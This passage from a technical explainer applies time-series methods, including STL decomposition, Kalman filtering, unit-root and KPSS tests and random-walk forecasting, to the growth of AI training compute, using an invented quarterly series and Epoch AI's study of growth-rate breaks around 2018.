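| 9 | −0.12 | 25.38 | 25.29 | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| 10 | +0.08 | 25.61 | 25.59 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 11 | −0.16 | 25.49 | 25.86 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| 12 | −0.02 | 26.76 | 26.10 | +0.14 | +0.51 |
| 13 | −0.05 | 26.15 | 26.32 | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| 14 | +0.12 | 26.35 | 26.48 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 15 | +0.48 | 26.83 | 26.62 | −0.14 | +0.35 |
| 16 | −0.19 | 26.49 | 26.78 | +0.14 | −0.43 |
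| 17 | +0.29 | 27.19 | 26.86 | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| 18 | +0.24 | 27.17 | 26.94 | −0.08 | +0.30 |
| 19 | −0.48 | 26.57 | 27.03 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| 20 | −0.08 | 27.30 | 27.11 | +0.14 | +0.04 |

A straight line fitted to the 20 values gives growth of 4.9x a year, close to the true 5x. The STL trend is much less accurate, giving 11x over the year to quarter 12 and only 2.2x over the year to quarter 20, although true growth never changed. The one-off run is only part of the reason, because the first figure would still be 7.6x without it. A nine-quarter window is too short for a series this noisy, so runs of high or low noise appear in the trend as changes in growth.

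One example in R Documentation sets the trend window to 1,000 to get a nearly straight trend line. Fitting a straight trend and a fixed seasonal pattern to the invented series again gives growth of 4.9x a year.

#### Where the one-off run goes

Ideally, all 0.8 of the one-off run would go into the remainder. Without the outer loop, each STL step is a weighted average, so an analyst can trace the run's effect separately from the rest of the series. The table shows how much of the 0.8 goes into each component in the quarter of the run, first with the run in the middle of the series and then with it in the last quarter.

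| One-off run and trend setting | Trend | Seasonal | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 12, nine-quarter window | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Quarter 12, straight trend | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Quarter 20, nine-quarter window | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Quarter 20, straight trend | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

With the nine-quarter window, more than a third of the one-off run in quarter 12 ends up outside the remainder, some of it in the seasonal component. Without that run, STL would put the fourth quarter at +0.01 and the first at +0.12, correctly making the first quarter the peak. The run raises the fourth quarter to +0.14 and makes it the peak instead, creating a false pattern of large fourth-quarter runs across all five years.

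The outer loop only partly reduces the influence of a one-off run. The median absolute remainder in the table is 0.18, so a quarter's weight falls to zero only when its remainder reaches about 1.05. Quarter 12, at 0.51, keeps 58 percent of its weight after the first outer pass. Further passes lower the weight, because the remainder grows as the quarter has less influence on the fit. If the cut-off and the other weights stayed the same, its weight would level off at about 0.3. For normally distributed noise, six times the median is about four standard deviations. A one-off run of 3.2 standard deviations is therefore too small for STL to discard entirely, even though it represents more than six times the expected compute.

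#### The same run in the last quarter

If the run falls in the last quarter of the series, no later values offset its effect on the trend. That quarter gets about half of the weight in its own trend estimate, so nearly half of the 0.8 goes into the trend. Growth over the final year then looks about 2.5 times too high, and a true rate of 5x a year would appear as 12x.

STL doesn't solve the problem that Chen and Liu found with outliers at the end of a series. A level shift that began in quarter 20 would produce the same 20 numbers as a one-off run, so no choice of window or weights could distinguish the two.

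One more quarter of data makes it much easier to tell a one-off run from a level shift. If the analyst knew the trend and seasonal pattern exactly, a value on the old trend line in quarter 21 would be about 170 times as likely after a one-off run as after a level shift. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the trend and seasonal pattern from the same short series, and there may be no data for quarter 21.

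### Measuring the strength of trend and season

STL always returns a seasonal component, even for pure noise. Analysts therefore measure how much of the variation each component explains:

trend strength = 1 − Var(R) ÷ Var(T + R)

seasonal strength = 1 − Var(R) ÷ Var(S + R)

Var is the variance, and negative results count as zero. *Chapter 4 Time series features* explains that if a series has a strong trend, the seasonally adjusted series should vary far more than the remainder. If there is little or no trend, the two variances should be about the same and the strength close to zero. Seasonal strength is measured the same way, but with the trend removed instead of the seasonal pattern.

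The invented series has a trend strength of 0.95. That confirms that compute rose a great deal, but it doesn't show that the growth was steady. A random walk with drift or a series whose growth rate doubled halfway through could score just as high.

The invented series has a seasonal strength of 0.19. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off* (Jerome and Simon, 2026), which compares forecasting methods on 30 datasets, treats seasonality as non-negligible from 0.05. The series is seasonal, as that rule implies, but the score is poor evidence for it. With 20 quarters and these settings, noise alone would score about 0.2 on average, because four seasonal averages can always fit some of the noise. The true pattern accounts for only 0.09. Most of the series in the paper are much longer, and even its one quarterly series has 44 values.

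To test whether a score is unusual, an analyst could remove the seasonal pattern, shuffle the remainders, run STL again and repeat this a few thousand times. The original score would count as evidence only if few of the shuffled series matched it.

### Does training compute have a season?

The growth studies described so far do not establish a seasonal pattern. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for frontier language models since 2020, which is not evidence for or against one. Annual budgets, conferences or holidays could plausibly push large releases towards particular months, but these are only guesses without a count of releases by quarter over several years.

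*The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) attributes strong seasonality in farm prices to biological production cycles. Its monthly series have 200 to 400 observations, or roughly 17 to 33 years, which the paper still describes as limited data. Frontier language models have about six years of data at the current growth rate, and no known seasonal cause comparable to a harvest.

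A seasonal pattern as small as the invented one would be very hard to detect. With noise of 0.25, the standard error of each seasonal value after five complete years is about 0.10, as large as the largest value in the pattern. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 19 years of data with no empty quarters. A much stronger pattern would be detectable sooner, but developers' habits may not stay the same long enough to produce one.

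Even a clear seasonal pattern might come only from differences in the number of releases per quarter, since the largest of many runs tends to be bigger than the largest of a few. With the scatter assumed earlier, eight releases in the fourth quarter and two in each of the others would raise the fourth-quarter value by about 0.43, more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest quarters in the invented pattern. An analyst should therefore count releases by quarter before looking for a seasonal pattern in compute, and leave out models whose release dates are only placeholders.

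#### Chip generations are not seasons

Training compute may also rise and fall with new generations of chips. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* measures how much computing performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, adjusted for inflation. It grew by an average of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, but unevenly. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips accounted for most spending. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 percent a year later.

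Chip generations don't repeat on fixed dates as seasons do. Each lasts as long as it takes to design a successor and make it in volume, which need not be a whole number of years. The Blackwell gains built up over more than a year, so STL with a period of four quarters would show them as a change in the trend's slope rather than as part of the seasonal component.

Suppose that improvements in performance per dollar reached training runs immediately, that everything else stayed steady, and that compute grew 5x a year on average. Growth would have been about 3.6x a year before mid-2024 and 6.7x a year afterwards. An analyst who began measuring in mid-2024 would see the faster growth and might project that rate indefinitely, even if developers had made no lasting change to their plans.

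In practice, the effect on training compute would be less sharp. Epoch AI counts chips when companies sell them, not when they go into use, and developers use many of them to run finished models. The time needed to install the chips, train a model and prepare its release would also spread the change over a longer period.

An analyst could set STL to look for a cycle of two or three years, but the data cover only 12 quarters and one change of chip generation, which is too little to estimate how often a pattern recurs. Sophaken, Rattanakornphan and colleagues (2026) argue in *LGTD* that when cycles drift or appear only at times, finding their length can be as hard as the decomposition itself. Their method doesn't need a cycle length. It fits one smooth trend to the whole series and then short straight lines to what remains, and any seasonal pattern appears as repetition among those lines. That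 would suit irregular chip generations better than STL does, but the data would need more than one transition to show any repetition. For now, it makes more sense to compare changes in the compute trend directly with data on chips.

### When not to use STL

ArcGIS's *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS*, a software manual, notes that users can run STL on any dataset but will get meaningful results only if it has a recurring pattern. If no such pattern has been established, an analyst who wants the growth rate of training compute should fit a straight line to the dated runs. The seasonal component adds three quantities to estimate, and in the invented series it did not change the growth rate of 4.9x.

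STL is also a poor choice if many quarters have no data. R's version stops by default if a value is missing. The worked example in Debian's copy fills gaps in atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements by repeating the last value. This does little harm there because carbon dioxide changes little from one month to the next, but training compute grows by half each quarter, so a repeated value would be too low.

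A running maximum is unsuitable too, because STL would put much of any one-off run in the trend.

### A trend model for sparse data

A local linear trend model can handle empty quarters and doesn't need a season. It describes compute with a level and a slope, both of which may change over time:

- Observation: y(t) = level(t) + measurement noise
- Level: level(t) = level(t−1) + slope(t−1) + level shock
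- Slope: slope(t) = slope(t−1) + slope shock

The slope is the growth rate per quarter. Level shocks move the path up or down permanently, and slope shocks change how fast it rises. Measurement noise affects only one observation and includes errors in the compute estimate and real one-off differences between runs.

The Kalman filter is a procedure for estimating the level and slope as the data arrive. Each quarter it predicts the new level and calculates how uncertain that prediction is. When a run appears, the filter compares it with the prediction and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. If the slope is known, the share of the gap that it closes, called the gain, is

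gain = variance of the prediction ÷ (variance of the prediction + variance of the noise)

In an invented example, the level last quarter was 26.00 with a standard error of 0.15, the slope is fixed at 0.175, and level shocks have a standard deviation of 0.10. The filter predicts 26.175 for this quarter, with a variance of 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0325. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the gain is 34 percent, so a training run 0.8 above the prediction raises the estimated level by 0.27, to about 26.45.

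If the quarter has no runs, the filter keeps its prediction unchanged. The standard error of the prediction for the following quarter rises from 0.18 to 0.21, and the gain rises from 34 to 40 percent. The next run therefore has more influence, as it should after a gap, and the analyst does not have to invent a value for the empty quarter.

The filter can also account for the quality of each estimate if the analyst converts the ranges behind Epoch AI's grades to standard deviations. The table shows the result for the run 0.8 above the prediction, assuming that estimation error is the only source of noise.

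| Grade | Standard deviation | Gain | Rise in estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 28% | 0.22 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 8% | 0.06 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 4% | 0.03 |

The same apparent record moves the trend about seven times as far if the developer reported its compute as if an analyst estimated it from rumours. Standard STL would treat both figures the same, because its weights depend only on how far each value lies from the fit.

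The filter estimates each quarter's level using only the data available at the time. A second calculation, called smoothing, works backwards from the end of the series and revises each estimate using later runs. Smoothing is better for describing the past, while the filter is better for checking how a forecasting rule would have performed. When the latest run differs from the forecast, the filter moves the level by a fraction of the difference, a compromise between treating the run as a one-off and treating it as a level shift. Later runs then move the estimate towards whichever is correct.

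The variances are difficult to choose. Software usually picks the values that make the observed series most likely, but 20 quarters contain little information about how often growth changes. The estimated variance of the slope shocks may well be zero, which would hold the growth rate constant in the model even if the true rate had drifted. An analyst should therefore try several plausible values and report how much the estimated growth rate changes.

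The variances also determine how long surprises last. If the level and slope have no shocks, the model is a straight line with noise around it, and a surprise affects only the observation in which it occurs. If the slope is fixed and there is no measurement noise, the model is a random walk with drift, and each surprise permanently shifts the level.

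## Testing whether growth persists

A trend-stationary series and a random walk with drift can fit the same history of training compute about equally well and lead to very different forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the random walk in a form that makes the difference easy to see. If y is the logarithm of compute, b is growth per quarter and e is each quarter's surprise, then

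y(t) = y(0) + b × t + e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)

A trend-stationary series follows the same straight line but adds only the current deviation instead of every surprise since the start.

That deviation can take years to fade. Suppose a record run uses five times the compute that the trend predicts. If 85 percent of each log deviation carries over to the next quarter, the forecast is 2.3 times the trend after one year and 1.3 times after three. In a random walk, the forecast stays at five times the trend.

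No published study appears to have run a unit-root, random-walk or Mann-Kendall test on AI training compute. Most published growth rates, such as Epoch AI's, come from exponential fits to resampled data. The tests below therefore use the invented 20-quarter series used earlier for STL.

Most of these tests start from a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst keeps unless the data strongly contradict it.

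| Test | Subject | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope test | Growth | The trend is flat | Compute has risen or fallen |
| Mann-Kendall | Growth | Every ordering of the values is equally likely | Later values tend to be higher or lower |
| Augmented Dickey-Fuller | Surprises | The series has a unit root | Surprises fade |
| KPSS | Surprises | The series is trend-stationary | Part of each surprise lasts |
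| Variance ratio | Surprises | The series is a random walk | Surprises fade if the ratio is below 1 and build up if it is above 1 |
| Hurst exponent | Surprises | Usually an estimate, compared with 0.5 | Not applicable |

### Has compute grown?

The slope test fits a straight line to log compute and divides the slope by its standard error. With 20 quarters, a ratio above about 2.1 or below about −2.1 is significant at the 5 percent level. The invented series has a slope of 0.172 with a standard error of 0.013, so the ratio is about 13.

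That standard error is valid only if deviations are independent. When half of each deviation carries over to the next quarter, the true standard error in a long series is about 1.7 times the ordinary one. Autocorrelation-robust standard errors, such as Newey and West's, correct for this by accounting for how deviations in nearby quarters move together, giving less weight to quarters further apart. The correction is unreliable in a short series. For example, the invented series has independent noise, so the correction should change little, but allowing for two quarters of carry-over lowers the standard error to 0.010.

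The Mann-Kendall test ignores the size of each change. It takes every pair of quarters and subtracts the number of pairs in which compute fell from the number in which it rose. The invented series has 190 pairs, of which 174 rise and 16 fall, giving a score of 158. Without a trend, the score would average zero with a standard deviation of

√(n × (n − 1) × (2n + 5) ÷ 18) = 31

The observed score is about five standard deviations above zero. Because the test uses only the order of the values, a one-off run at a hundred times the trend has no more influence than one at ten times. The test does not measure how fast compute is growing, and it is useless on a running maximum, which can never produce a falling pair.

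Both tests are unreliable if the series is a random walk, because a random walk can move far in one direction even without drift. Over 20 quarters, the ordinary standard error of the slope is only about a fifth of the true uncertainty, and the slope is statistically significant in roughly two out of three such series. Robust standard errors reduce this problem but can't remove it, because each shock permanently changes the level of the series.

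A safer test is to divide average quarterly growth by its standard error. This test stays valid when surprises are permanent, and Farmer and Lafond used it to decide which technologies had improved. For the invented series, average growth is 0.16 a quarter with a standard error of 0.11, so the statistic falls from 13 to 1.5. The test does not detect growth at the 5 percent level, even though the series grows 5x a year. In a trend-stationary series, an unusually large run raises growth in one quarter and lowers it in the next, which makes growth look more erratic than it is.

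The choice of statistical model also affects the interval around a growth rate. For 20 quarters, a standard deviation of 0.25 and growth of 5x a year, the 90 percent interval is about 4.3x to 5.8x if deviations from the trend are independent. If the 0.25 is instead the standard deviation of permanent surprises, the interval is about 2.1x to 12x. Resampling AI models as though their deviations were independent would miss most of that extra uncertainty.

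Real training compute has grown too much since 2020 to explain easily as a random walk without drift. Epoch AI estimates that the trend among top-5 language models rose by a factor of about 10,000, or 4 OOM. If quarterly surprises had a standard deviation of 0.25 OOM, a driftless random walk would typically move 1.2 OOM in six years, less than a third of that rise. If the surprises were twice as large, the rise would be only 1.6 standard deviations of the six-year change, and the evidence for drift would be much weaker.

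None of this establishes that growth is continuing, because a series that grew for four years and then stopped for one would still pass the slope test easily. An analyst can repeat the test on recent quarters, but eight quarters with independent deviations of 0.25 would give a 90 percent interval of about 2.5x to 10x around a true rate of 5x. The analyst could conclude from that interval that compute is still growing, but could not tell whether growth has slowed by a third.

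### Do surprises fade?

The augmented Dickey-Fuller test, or ADF, measures whether a series tends to return to its trend. *Exploring Over-stationarization in Deep Learning-based Bus/Tram Arrival Time Prediction* (2025) gives the regression with a trend:

change in y(t) = α + β × t + γ × y(t−1) + lagged changes + error

If γ is negative, growth tends to slow or reverse after a value above the trend. If γ is zero, the series has no tendency to return to the trend and has a unit root, which is the null hypothesis. The lagged changes account for short-term carry-over in growth. The statistic is γ divided by its standard error, as in an ordinary regression, but the cut-off is stricter. With a trend and 20 quarters, the statistic has to be below about −3.7 to reject a unit root at the 5 percent level, compared with about −1.7 for an ordinary one-sided test.

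Without lagged changes, the test on the invented series gives a γ of −1.01 and a statistic of −4.1, so it correctly rejects the unit root. This is an easy case for the test because a γ near −1 means that deviations disappear within a quarter.

A unit root test on training compute should include a time trend. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* explains that a regression without one can capture steady growth only through a unit root with drift, which biases the test towards finding a unit root. Adding an unnecessary trend makes the test less likely to detect that surprises fade, but compute has grown so much that this isn't the main worry.

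Failure to reject a unit root does not show that there is one. Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt, in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, suggest that many economic series may simply contain too little information. Their test, now called KPSS with the addition of Shin's name, makes a stationary series the null hypothesis. The analyst fits a trend and keeps a running total S of the deviations from it. The statistic is

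KPSS = sum of S(t)² ÷ (n² × long-run variance of the deviations)

Deviations that fade quickly change sign often, which keeps the running total small. A random walk stays above or below the fitted line for long stretches, so the total grows. For long series with a trend, Kagalwala (2022) gives a cut-off of 0.148 at the 5 percent level in *kpsstest*. The statistic for the invented series is 0.09, so KPSS does not reject trend-stationarity. Cut-offs for long series can mislead when applied to short ones, and Kagalwala's software calculates separate values for any length from 10 to 400 observations.

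Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, set out what an analyst can conclude from running both kinds of test:

| Unit-root test | KPSS | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reject | Rejects | Unit root |
| Rejects | Does not reject | Stationary |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | Too little information |
| Rejects | Rejects | At least one test is wrong, perhaps because the model is |

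The last outcome occurs in real data. In *StaFIR*, Egger and Linger (2026) tested prices from four financial markets after a transformation that removes part of the prices' long-term memory. ADF rejected a unit root every time, and KPSS also rejected stationarity in 69 percent of cases. One possible reason is that surprises can fade so slowly that neither model describes them well.

#### Variance ratios

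The variance ratio compares growth over long and short periods:

VR(k) = variance of growth over k quarters ÷ (k × variance of growth over one quarter)

In a random walk, four independent surprises accumulate over four quarters, so the variance of the four-quarter change is four times that of the one-quarter change, and the ratio is 1. In a trend-stationary series with independent deviations, only the first and last deviations contribute to the variance of a change. That variance is therefore the same over any period, and the four-quarter ratio is 0.25. A ratio above 1 means surprises tend to be followed by others in the same direction.

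The invented series has a four-quarter ratio of about 0.4 after a small-sample correction. That looks far from 1, but if the series were a random walk, the standard error with m quarterly changes would be approximately

√(2 × (2k − 1) × (k − 1) ÷ (3 × k × m))

With 19 changes and k = 4, the standard error is 0.43. The ratio is only 1.4 standard errors below 1, so the test does not reject a random walk, although the ADF test did on the same data.

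#### The Hurst exponent

The Hurst exponent, H, measures how long memory lasts in a series. An analyst can estimate it from quarterly growth by the rescaled range method, which divides the data into windows and keeps a running total of the deviations from each window's average. The range of that total, divided by the window's standard deviation, grows roughly as the window length raised to the power H. If quarterly growth has no memory, H is 0.5. A higher value means that fast growth tends to follow fast growth and slow growth to follow slow growth, so deviations from the average build up.

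Short windows bias the estimate of H upwards. Even if each quarter's growth were independent, windows of 5 to 20 quarters would give an H of about 0.63. Estimating H from log compute instead of its growth will usually give a value close to 1, whether or not surprises fade. Jerome and Simon found that the measure saturated near 1 for series with long memory, so they reported it only for reference.

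#### A unit root is compatible with no growth

Coal prices illustrate how surprises could last without any growth. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by about a factor of three with no long-term trend, and Farmer and Lafond report that the data cannot rule out a random walk without drift. A high Hurst exponent does not establish growth either, since a decline can also persist.

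### Why 20 to 60 quarters settle so little

Twenty quarters of data cover five years, and 60 cover the whole period since about 2011. That would be enough to tell a random walk from a series whose surprises vanish within a quarter. Surprises that fade more slowly are more plausible, because a large budget or a new data centre could affect several training runs, but they are harder to distinguish from a random walk.

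Amano and van Norden simulated stationary series in which 85 percent of a deviation carried over each period, so in quarterly data about half would remain after a year. They used the Phillips-Perron test, which is similar to ADF but corrects for short-term carry-over without adding lagged changes. With 50 observations and moderate additional carry-over, the test failed to detect stationarity in 92 percent of the series. Combining it with KPSS reduced the share wrongly classified as having a unit root to 29 percent, mainly because more results became inconclusive.

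Those simulations did not include a trend, and including one makes the task harder. With 85 percent carry-over, the true four-quarter variance ratio is 0.80, compared with 1 for a random walk. Even with 60 quarters of data, the standard error is 0.24, so the result would usually be indistinguishable from a random walk. It would take more than 300 quarters, or about 80 years, for 0.80 to be two standard errors below 1.

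Monthly data would not solve the problem. A deviation that keeps 85 percent of its size over a quarter keeps about 95 percent over a month, so each monthly observation contains less information about whether the deviation fades. Most months would also have no frontier release. Bootstrap tests, such as those in the R package *bootUR* (2020), can replace cut-offs designed for long series with ones suited to the data, but they can't make up for having too few years of data.

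Errors in the compute estimates have the opposite effect and can make a random walk look stationary. If one quarter's estimate is too high, the next will probably appear to fall back, as if a surprise had faded. In one simulation by Amano and van Norden, changes in a random walk partly reversed themselves in this way. With 100 observations, the Phillips-Perron test wrongly rejected the unit root 99 percent of the time. Adding the KPSS test cut the error rate to 28 percent.

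That simulation corresponds to measurement errors about 4.5 times as large as the real quarterly surprises, which is extreme but possible for training compute. The range for Epoch AI's Likely grade implies errors of 0.61 OOM, so the ratio would reach 4.5 if real surprises were about 0.14 OOM. An ADF rejection is therefore weak evidence unless most of the runs have well-documented compute.

#### How a break imitates a unit root

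A longer series is also more likely to include a change in the growth rate. Suppose compute grows 10x a year for 20 quarters and 2.5x a year for the next 20, with independent noise of 0.25 throughout. Only the slope changes, and no surprise lasts into the next quarter. If an analyst fits one straight line to all 40 quarters, compute will be below the line at the start, well above it in the middle and below it again at the end. Apart from noise, the values stay above the line for 20 quarters in a row, and about 70 percent of each deviation seems to carry over to the next quarter.

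Perron showed that standard tests cannot reject a unit root when the true series is stationary around a trend with a single break, however long the series is. When he allowed for a break in 1929, he rejected the unit root for 11 of 14 long American series.

Perron took the dates of his breaks from outside events. An analyst who picks the date by searching the data needs a stricter cut-off for significance, since some date will usually improve the fit by chance. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* also considers a trend whose slope changes partway through the sample. The treatment of breaks matters for compute because any series that starts in 2010 probably includes a slowdown around 2018. Outliers can also suggest a break. Epoch AI found that including the two AlphaGo systems made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

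### What the wrong model costs

When the tests are inconclusive, an analyst still has to produce a forecast. For example, the analyst might have 20 quarters of data and a σ of 0.25, where σ is the standard deviation of the data around the trend line in the trend-stationary model and of each quarter's unexpected change in the random walk.

The error of a forecast from the fitted line has three sources: the scatter of the new run, uncertainty about the height of the line and uncertainty about its slope. The forecast for eight quarters ahead is 17.5 quarters from the middle of the data, and the squared distances of the 20 quarters from the middle add up to 665, so

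variance = σ² × (1 + 1/20 + 17.5²/665) = σ² × 1.51

The standard error is 0.31 OOM, or a factor of 2.0 either way.

For the random walk, Farmer and Lafond derive the variance of a forecast h quarters ahead from m past changes:

variance = σ² × (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from future surprises, which accumulate, and the h²/m term comes from uncertainty about the average growth rate. Twenty quarters of data give 19 quarterly changes, so the variance of a forecast eight quarters ahead is σ² × (8 + 64/19), or σ² × 11.4. The forecast's standard error is 0.84 OOM, a factor of 7.0.

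| Quarters ahead | Trend line | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 OOM (1.9x) | 0.26 OOM (1.8x) |
| 4 | 0.29 OOM (1.9x) | 0.55 OOM (3.5x) |
| 8 | 0.31 OOM (2.0x) | 0.84 OOM (7.0x) |
| 20 | 0.38 OOM (2.4x) | 1.60 OOM (40x) |

The choice between the trend-stationary model and the random walk hardly affects forecasts for the next quarter, but it matters a great deal two years ahead. If the latest run is on the trend at 10^26 FLOP and growth is 5x a year, both models give a central forecast of 2.5×10^27 FLOP for the largest new run in the quarter two years later. The 95 percent range is about 6×10^26 to 1×10^28 FLOP under the trend-stationary model and 6×10^25 to 1×10^29 FLOP under the random walk. The chance that this run exceeds 10^28 FLOP is about 1 in 40 under the trend-stationary model and nearly 1 in 4 under the random walk.

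These figures assume that σ is known. Farmer and Lafond's small-sample correction, which accounts for estimating σ from only 19 changes, raises the random-walk error from 0.84 to 0.89 OOM.

The comparison also assumes that the analyst chose the right model each time. The next table includes the wrong choices and shows, for forecasts eight quarters ahead, the typical error the analyst would calculate and the error the forecast would actually have.

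| True series | Forecasting model | Calculated error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend-stationary | Trend line | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| Trend-stationary | Random walk | 17x | 2.8x |
| Random walk | Trend line | 2.4x | 9.4x |
| Random walk | Random walk | 7.0x | 7.0x |

Using a random walk when surprises fade makes the forecast somewhat worse and its stated range far too wide. The range would be of little use for planning, but the outcome would almost always fall inside it. The opposite mistake, fitting a trend line to a random walk, is more dangerous because the analyst would report an error of 2.4x when the real one was 9.4x. The random walk is therefore the safer choice for the range unless there is good evidence that surprises fade.

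### How the random walk performed on other technologies

Farmer and Lafond faced the same shortage of data. Their series for individual technologies were typically 15 or 20 years long, and they considered most much too short for unit-root tests. Instead, they tested forecasts and pooled the results across many technologies.

The researchers collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and household goods, and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. For each one, they pretended to be at some date in the past, estimated the rate of change from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year for which they had data. They then moved forward a year and repeated this. The method, called hindcasting, produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. To put fast and slow technologies on the same scale, they divided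 each error by the technology's recent volatility.

Errors grew with the forecast horizon almost as h + h²/m predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what the simple random walk implied. Forecasts from overlapping years are not independent, so Farmer and Lafond simulated complete artificial datasets to test whether chance could explain the gap, and found that it could not.

A modified random walk, which adds 63 percent of each year's surprise to the following year's change, fitted much better. Under this model, surprises tend to build up before they level off. The observed errors were consistent with it at horizons from 1 to 20 years. If compute in the example followed the same pattern from quarter to quarter, the eight-quarter error would rise from 0.84 to 1.12 OOM, or from 7x to 13x.

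Forecasts also improved as Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes in their main comparison. Older data would have helped less if growth rates had often changed permanently. The series did contain structural breaks, but they weren't frequent or large enough to make past trends useless for forecasting. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

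This supports using a random walk as the default for technologies with short histories. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk was more accurate on average than a fitted trend line, especially over short horizons. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this kind of forecast with one based on cumulative production, as in Wright's law. The production-based forecasts, which add an explanation for the trend, were only slightly better, and in the vast majority of cases the two methods erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

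The evidence is less reassuring about whether growth will continue. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies based on their full history, so they excluded 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to exclude. Similarly, anyone studying the compute trend has chosen it partly because it has lasted.

Training compute also grows much faster than any of these technologies improved. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57 percent a year. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also more volatile. Extending that relationship to growth of 5x a year gives yearly surprises of about 0.54 OOM, close to the 0.50 OOM that quarterly surprises of 0.25 OOM produce in a random walk. This agreement makes the worked example more plausible, but it depends on extrapolating to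 nearly twice the fastest rate in the data.

Another difference is that Farmer and Lafond studied costs, whereas training compute is a quantity that developers choose. In exploratory work on production, Farmer and Lafond found that quantities seemed more likely than costs to depart systematically from exponential growth. Whether chips improve quickly or slowly, a developer can keep increasing compute for a while by spending more, and can stop when the money runs out.

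## Breaks in the growth rate and one-off runs, 2010 to 2024

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI looked for changes in the growth rate by fitting four curves to the same training runs and comparing the results.

### Four curves for the same runs

In these formulas, y is the base-10 logarithm of compute, t is the release date in years and τ is the date of a break:

- Simple exponential: y = a + b × t
- Kinked exponential: y = a + b × t + c × (t − τ), with the last term added only after τ
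- Discontinuous exponential: the kinked formula plus a jump, d, after τ
- Hyperbola, in one common form: y = a − k × log₁₀(T − t)

The kinked line changes slope at the break but stays connected. The discontinuous line can also jump up or down. On a hyperbola, growth keeps speeding up until compute becomes infinite at date T, so the curve can only describe a limited period.

A line with a break always fits at least as closely as a line without one. The Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, therefore adds a penalty for each parameter:

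BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of runs, k is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the runs and the curve. A lower score is better. With 100 runs, each extra parameter adds 4.6 points, so it has to reduce the RSS by at least 4.5 percent to be worth including. A difference of 10 points corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of the lower-scoring curve, if the runs' deviations from the curve are independent.

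Cross-validation tests each curve on runs held back from fitting. Epoch AI split the runs into ten groups, fitted each curve to nine of them, measured its squared error on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been held back once. If the groups mix early and late runs, as they usually do, this tests how well a curve fills gaps in the record, which is easier than forecasting the next run.

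For the bootstrap, Epoch AI fitted the curves to 1,000 random resamples of its models, which gives intervals for both the break date and the growth rate.

Epoch AI searched for the break date with the lowest BIC, requiring at least ten models on each side. The published scores and significance tests imply that it counted three parameters for a kink and four for a kink with a jump, one more than each adds to the curve. The extra parameter offsets part of the advantage that a searched date has over one fixed in advance.

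Ten models can still be too few to estimate a growth rate reliably. Among all notable models since 2010, the simple exponential had the lowest BIC, but an exponential with a kink, where the growth rate changes, scored better in 42 percent of the bootstrap samples. Some of those kinks left only a short stretch of data at the end, so the interval for recent growth ran from 3.9x to 107,494x a year.

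### The slowdown around 2018

The evidence for a break is much stronger among frontier models, which the study defines as the running top 10. The table gives Epoch AI's results with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The study's tables label the ranges in brackets as 90 percent intervals, but the accompanying text mentions 80 percent.

| Sample and curve | BIC compared with simple | Cross-validation error | Recent growth per year | Break |
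|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo, simple | 0 | 0.74 | 5.3x | None |
| With AlphaGo, kinked | −37.9 (−56.3 to −22.9) | 0.63 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | January 2018 |
| With AlphaGo, discontinuous | −44.2 (−72.1 to −23.9) | 0.60 | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | June 2018 |
| With AlphaGo, hyperbola | +36.7 (27.0 to 49.9) | 1.02 | Not constant | None |
| Without, simple | 0 | 0.53 | 5.3x | None |
| Without, kinked | −20.9 (−38.7 to −8.8) | 0.51 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 |
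| Without, discontinuous | −19.2 (−41.5 to −7.4) | 0.54 | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | August 2018 |
| Without, hyperbola | +39.1 (25.6 to 54.2) | 0.76 | Not constant | None |

Epoch AI prefers to summarize the data with the kinked line fitted without the AlphaGo systems, in which growth slows to 4.2x a year. The break date is uncertain, ranging from October 2016 to August 2019. The hyperbola fits poorly in both samples, so the growth rate of frontier compute was not rising over the period as a whole.

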